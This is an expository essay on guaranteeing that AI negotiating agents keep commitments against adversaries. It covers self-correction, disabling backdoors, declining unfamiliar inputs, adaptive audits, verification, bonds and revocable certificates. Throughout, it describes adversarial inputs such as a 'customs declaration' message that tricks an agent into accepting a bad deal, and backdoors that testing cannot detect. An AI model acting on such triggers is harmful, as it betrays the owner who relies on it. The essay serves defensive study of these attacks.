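For some mathematical functions, a low average error rate is enough to get a guarantee on every input. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes self-correction as turning a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their results.

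Take a function with the property $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, such as multiplying by 7 and keeping only the remainder after division by 101. A program $P$ is supposed to compute $f$ but is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, and nobody knows which. To find $f(x)$, draw a number $r$ uniformly from 0 to 100 and compute

$$P(x+r)-P(r).$$

If both calls to the program return the right value, the result is $f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x)$. For $x=40$ and $r=83$, the sum $x+r$ is 123, which is 22 modulo 101. The program should return 53 for 22 and 76 for 83. The difference is $-23$, which is 78 modulo 101. Computing $f(40)$ directly gives the same value, since $7\times 40=280$ is also 78 modulo 101.

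The input $r$ is uniformly random, and so is $x+r$, because adding a fixed number only shifts the range around. Each call is therefore wrong with probability $p$, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $2p$. This holds for every $x$, including one that a counterparty chose because $P$ fails on it. The owner can repeat the calculation with fresh random numbers each time and take the majority result. If $p$ is 1%, a single attempt is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the majority of 15 attempts is wrong less than one time in a billion.

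So 30,000 tests on uniformly drawn inputs would be enough if none found an error. They would put $p$ at 1 in 10,000 or less. The corrected program would then err with probability at most 2 in 10,000 on any input $x$ the counterparty picks, because the original program runs only on inputs that look random.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) applies this idea to backdoors. Its introductory example is an addition program that is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs. The correction procedure splits each sum into random parts, recombines the answers and takes a majority vote, without looking for the errors. According to the paper, the same approach can disable a backdoor in a trained model without detecting it, for a variety of machine-learning tasks.

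Self-correction needs a way to turn any situation into several random ones whose correct answers determine the answer to the original, and a negotiating policy lacks the structure for this. Nobody can add a random message $r$ to an offer written as a customs declaration, ask the policy about the sum and about $r$, and subtract one reply from the other to get the correct reply to the offer. There is also no known equation for how the decision to accept a deal depends on its details.

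Under the 40-unit commitment, the correct answer depends only on the share. The owner could therefore extract the share from the message, put it into 15 randomly chosen messages from the file, and take the policy's majority answer. The counterparty's wording would then never reach the policy. But the counterparty could instead attack the component that extracts the share. If a message makes that component read "1" as "41", all 15 messages will contain the wrong share. And if the owner trusts the component, the network isn't needed for that decision, because a single line of code can compare the share with 40.

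### Declining unfamiliar situations

Another possibility is to let the policy decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a guarantee for test inputs that an adversary chooses without any restriction. The procedure runs in this order:

1. A learner trains a yes-or-no classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples drawn from a distribution, here $D$.
2. Nature draws $n$ further inputs from $D$, and the adversary replaces as many of them as it likes with anything it likes. It can see $h$, the training data and the learner's algorithm.
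3. The learner looks at the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer and which to decline.

To decide, the learner searches for other classifiers that agree with $h$ on all the training examples but disagree with it on many inputs in the batch. The training data can't show which classifier is right about those inputs, so the learner declines them. It repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

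With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then gives wrong answers on at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of the batch, and would decline at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of the original inputs from $D$. Here

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's complexity introduced with the backdoor game. For $d = 10$, $n=30{,}000$ and 95% confidence, $\epsilon^*$ is about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size. Large neural networks typically have a much higher VC dimension than 10, which makes the formula useless for them at any realistic sample size.

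The learner needs the batch because an adversary that has found one error can repeat it, and any method that judges each input by itself will keep making the same mistake. In a batch, a thousand customs declarations stand out if the training data contained none. *Beyond Perturbations* demonstrates this with handwritten letters that a classifier got wrong, copied many times into the test set.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't protect any single deal. One customs declaration in a batch of 30,000 offers can succeed without bringing the batch near the permitted error rate. An owner who reviews all offers together and answers them once a day can limit the losses from a reused failure, but this doesn't help an owner who makes one large deal, because the batch contains only that deal.

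Kalai and Kanade improved the bound by putting a price on declining. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $\alpha$, the average cost per input is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\alpha\times(\text{share of inputs the adversary replaced})+\frac{2d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the example, the last term is about 1.1%, compared with the earlier 10%. Suppose accepting a low offer costs the owner 39 units, handing an offer to a human costs 1 unit, and counterparties construct one offer in 1,000. The average loss is then at most about 0.42 units per offer, nearly all of it from the last term. The learner does as well as if somebody had pointed out the constructed offers and it had declined exactly those. Like the earlier result, this one assumes the correct answers follow some rule in the class the learner considers.

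Declining to act can itself break a commitment, because doing nothing is also an action. The agent that must refuse low offers can decline by refusing, which keeps the commitment intact, though it will occasionally turn down a good offer because the wording was strange. But if a firm has promised to ship goods whenever its partner does, an agent that declines to act has broken the promise. An owner who wants to cheat could then create an unfamiliar situation and blame the agent's caution. Such an agent needs a human to take over, or a rule that it ships when in doubt.

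### Letting the opponent choose the tests

Tests can come from a distribution that the owner would not choose. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose that defendants in American criminal trials should choose the tests for software whose output the prosecution uses as evidence. Their main example is software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample from a crime scene points to the defendant. In 2016, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

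Existing validation studies are of little use to a defendant, partly because of who runs them. Of eight studies of one program, TrueAllele, seven had the chief executive of the company that makes it as a co-author. Even an independent study measures average accuracy over its own test cases. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that is always right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. Its average accuracy would be high, but it would be certain to fail a defendant whose sample is in the 1%.

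Under their proposal, the defence picks a family of distributions and a standard of performance, and the software passes only if it meets the standard on every distribution in the family. One distribution might contain mixtures from two people with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, and another might contain mixtures analysed on the same make of laboratory equipment. If there are too few samples to measure performance with confidence, the software fails.

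Testing several distributions separately bounds the highest of their average violation rates instead of a single average, but it requires more tests. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000 on every one of 20 distributions, the owner needs about 60,000 tests per distribution, or 1.2 million in total, with no violations.

Abebe and colleagues exclude trivial test distributions, such as one containing only a single known failure. This makes sense in court because nobody selected the defendant's DNA to make the software fail, and rules of evidence already require tests to be relevant. In a negotiation, a counterparty can present the known failure whenever it likes, so a distribution containing only that failure is the relevant one.

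The proposal also relies on the defence wanting to reveal any failure it finds. A partner who depends on a promise wants to reveal failures, because doing so saves it from a bad deal. But a proposer who faces the agent that refuses low offers would rather keep the customs declaration secret, let the agent pass the test, and use the declaration later. Tests chosen by the counterparty are therefore good evidence for a promise but poor evidence for a threat, so an owner who wants to test a threat has to pay somebody else to search for failures.

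### Auditing by betting

A skilled searcher chooses each test based on earlier results and stops when the results look convincing. This invalidates the usual statistics, which assume a sampling plan and number of tests fixed in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a search can establish.

They treat the audit as a series of bets. The model's claim is that its success rate is at least $q$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. The auditor starts with one unit of play money. Before each test, the auditor picks a subgroup and bets that the model does worse there. In the simplest version, the auditor's money after $t$ tests is

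$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\Pr(Y_k \mid \text{success rate } q-\delta)}{\Pr(Y_k \mid \text{success rate } q)},$$

where $Y_k$ is the result of test $k$ and $\delta$ is a margin that the auditor sets beforehand. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the auditor bets on a success rate of 0.5. Each failure multiplies the money by $0.5/0.1=5$, and each success multiplies it by $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. Two failures in the first two tests turn 1 unit into 25.

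If the model's claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the auditor's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20, whatever the auditor tests and whenever the auditor stops. An auditor who reaches that amount can reject the claim at the usual 5% level. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 tests.

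Passing an audit shows less than failing one. Zhou and colleagues test a second claim, that this auditor's strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within a stated budget of tests. Rejecting that claim means the model has passed this auditor's search. They prove that no valid procedure can meaningfully reject it before the budget runs out. A pass is evidence that the model has no failing subgroup only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed. In the experiments, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed a model that had a simulated weakness.

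Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as unstable housing, from medical notes. Its output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of fact. Their adaptive auditor was not given these categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones with low match rates.

In these experiments, the target subgroups made up at least 5% of inputs, while the customs declaration makes up a millionth. The theory allows a smaller $\epsilon$, but the auditor then needs a larger budget to find a much smaller target. The method makes an adaptive search statistically valid, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find.

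### What a failed search shows

If a search would find an existing failure with probability $s$, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a failure by $1-s$. Someone who put the probability of a findable failure at 50% should lower it to 9% if $s$ is 0.9, but only to 44% if $s$ is 0.2.

The owner can estimate $s$ by having a separate team plant failures in copies of the policy and counting how many the searchers find. But planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The estimate also applies only to searchers of similar skill, and the attackers of the hardened KataGo networks differed widely in skill.

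Owners usually retrain the policy on whatever a search finds and then search again. This makes the next failure take longer to find, as it did for the story filter of Ziegler and colleagues, but it may never remove every failure. Suppose each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. A counterparty with a thousand times the tester's computing power can then find about ten failures that the tester missed, and it needs only one. A search that finds no violation therefore supports a claim about effort, such as "finding a violation takes more than 1,000 hours of skilled work". Whether that protects the owner depends on the size of the deal.

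### Proving that there is no failure

A proof covers every situation in a stated set, including ones nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues divide the proof methods that existed in 2019 into exact and conservative ones. Given a classifier, an input and a radius, an exact method determines whether any change to the input within that radius alters the classifier's answer. A conservative method either certifies that no such change exists or is inconclusive, and it may be inconclusive even when no such change exists.

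Many conservative methods work through the network layer by layer and track the range of values each unit could take. These ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges gives a range from $-1$ to 1. After many layers, the computed range may include a violation that no real input can cause.

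Exact methods avoid this but need far more computation. Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for each input. Networks of that size also had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. No conservative method for ordinary networks had worked at the scale of ImageNet. These findings describe the field in 2019 and are not current limits.

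Verification also requires stating exactly what to prove, and faster computers would not solve that problem. Most of this research examines whether small changes to one input alter the answer. But the agent is committed to refusing every message that offers less than 40 units, so a verifier needs an exact definition of those messages. The definition is easy for a form with a separate field for the share, and the verifier can treat the other fields as ranges. For free text, someone would first have to write a formal rule that recognises every way of offering 1 unit, including the customs declaration.

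When a policy's maker may be dishonest, a buyer can require the maker to prove that the policy always refuses low offers, and reject any policy that comes without a proof. Testing isn't enough, because the theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that no efficient tester can distinguish certain backdoored networks from clean ones. But no correct proof can exist for a policy that sometimes accepts low offers. This requirement makes honest makers build networks simple enough to verify, and they will sometimes fail to get a proof for a policy that is actually safe.

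A policy is easiest to verify when a short program makes the committed decision. The owner can let the network handle the conversation and add a line of code that blocks any acceptance when the share field is below 40. Anyone who can read that line knows what it does, as with CooperateBot. This works only for commitments that fit such a rule, and counterparties will look for whatever the rule leaves out. If the agent accepts a share of 40 and also agrees to pay a handling fee of 39, the code allows the deal and the owner is left with 1 unit. Schelling's negotiator used fringe benefits in the same way.

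### Bonds

Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a certificate does not by itself constrain a policy's behaviour after inspection ends. The remaining remedies attach consequences to what the policy does in use.

An owner who makes a promise can deposit a bond that goes to the partner if the policy breaks it. In the shipping example, with a bond of $B$ and a probability $q$ of a violation, the partner's average payoff is

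$$3(1-q)+Bq.$$

If $B$ is 3, this equals 3 for every value of $q$, so the partner no longer needs to know the violation rate or who controls the situation. An owner that cheats forfeits the bond and is left with $5-3=2$, less than the 3 it would get by keeping the promise.

The bond has to cover the full loss of 3 units, as if a violation were certain. An insurer who relied only on the clean test would expect an average loss of at most $3\times 1/10{,}000=0.0003$ units per deal, but a bond of that size would neither compensate the partner nor deter the owner. An honest owner can still use the test to estimate how little the full bond is likely to cost if nobody steers towards a violation. But the owner has to set aside the full amount for every open deal, so 1,000 deals at once tie up 3,000 units.

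A partner who can influence the situation would gain by provoking a violation if the bond were above 3. A bond that large may still be necessary if some violations go undetected. The owner could then pay 3 to the partner and the rest to a third party, such as a charity.

Bonds are less useful for backing a threat. An owner who forfeits money whenever the agent accepts a low offer has a stronger reason to look for failures, but the customs declaration still gets the agent to accept, and the owner now loses the bond as well as the 39 units. It would help to remove the proposer's gain, which the owner can do by announcing before the talks that any deal giving the owner less than 40 units is void. If a court will enforce this, a proposer who finds the customs declaration gains nothing from using it. The owner's commitment then depends on the contract and the court instead of the neural network.

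### Certificates that someone can revoke

A certificate that can be withdrawn can also limit the number of violations. Suppose an inspector checks every completed deal and withdraws the certificate after the first violation. If deals happen one at a time and partners stop dealing once the certificate is withdrawn, there can be at most one violation, however well the owner or a counterparty chooses the situation. If 50 deals are open when the first violation occurs, there can be up to 50 violations.

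Checking only some of the deals takes less work but allows more violations. If an owner cheats in every deal, an inspector who checks a random 10% of them catches the owner after 10 violations on average. The threat of losing future business also weakens as the last deal approaches. An owner who cheats once gains 2 units but has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 2 units in every later deal, so the owner gains on average by cheating when fewer than 10 deals are left. Partners who know the end date will foresee this and stop dealing earlier, which leaves the owner less to lose and makes cheating worthwhile even sooner. A bond avoids this problem because it is worth as much in the last deal as in the first.

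The inspector also needs to allow for honest failures, and random tests help with this. A policy with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary situations has a 9.5% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 deals, so withdrawing the certificate after one violation would punish about one honest owner in ten. Waiting for the third violation reduces this to about one in 6,500, but lets a dishonest owner cheat three times. If random tests establish a lower maximum violation rate for ordinary situations, the inspector can allow fewer violations without punishing more honest owners.

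Revocation works only if someone notices the violation and can prove it. It also comes after the harm, so it suits an agent that makes thousands of small deals. For a single deal large enough to ruin the partner, protection has to be in place before the policy acts.
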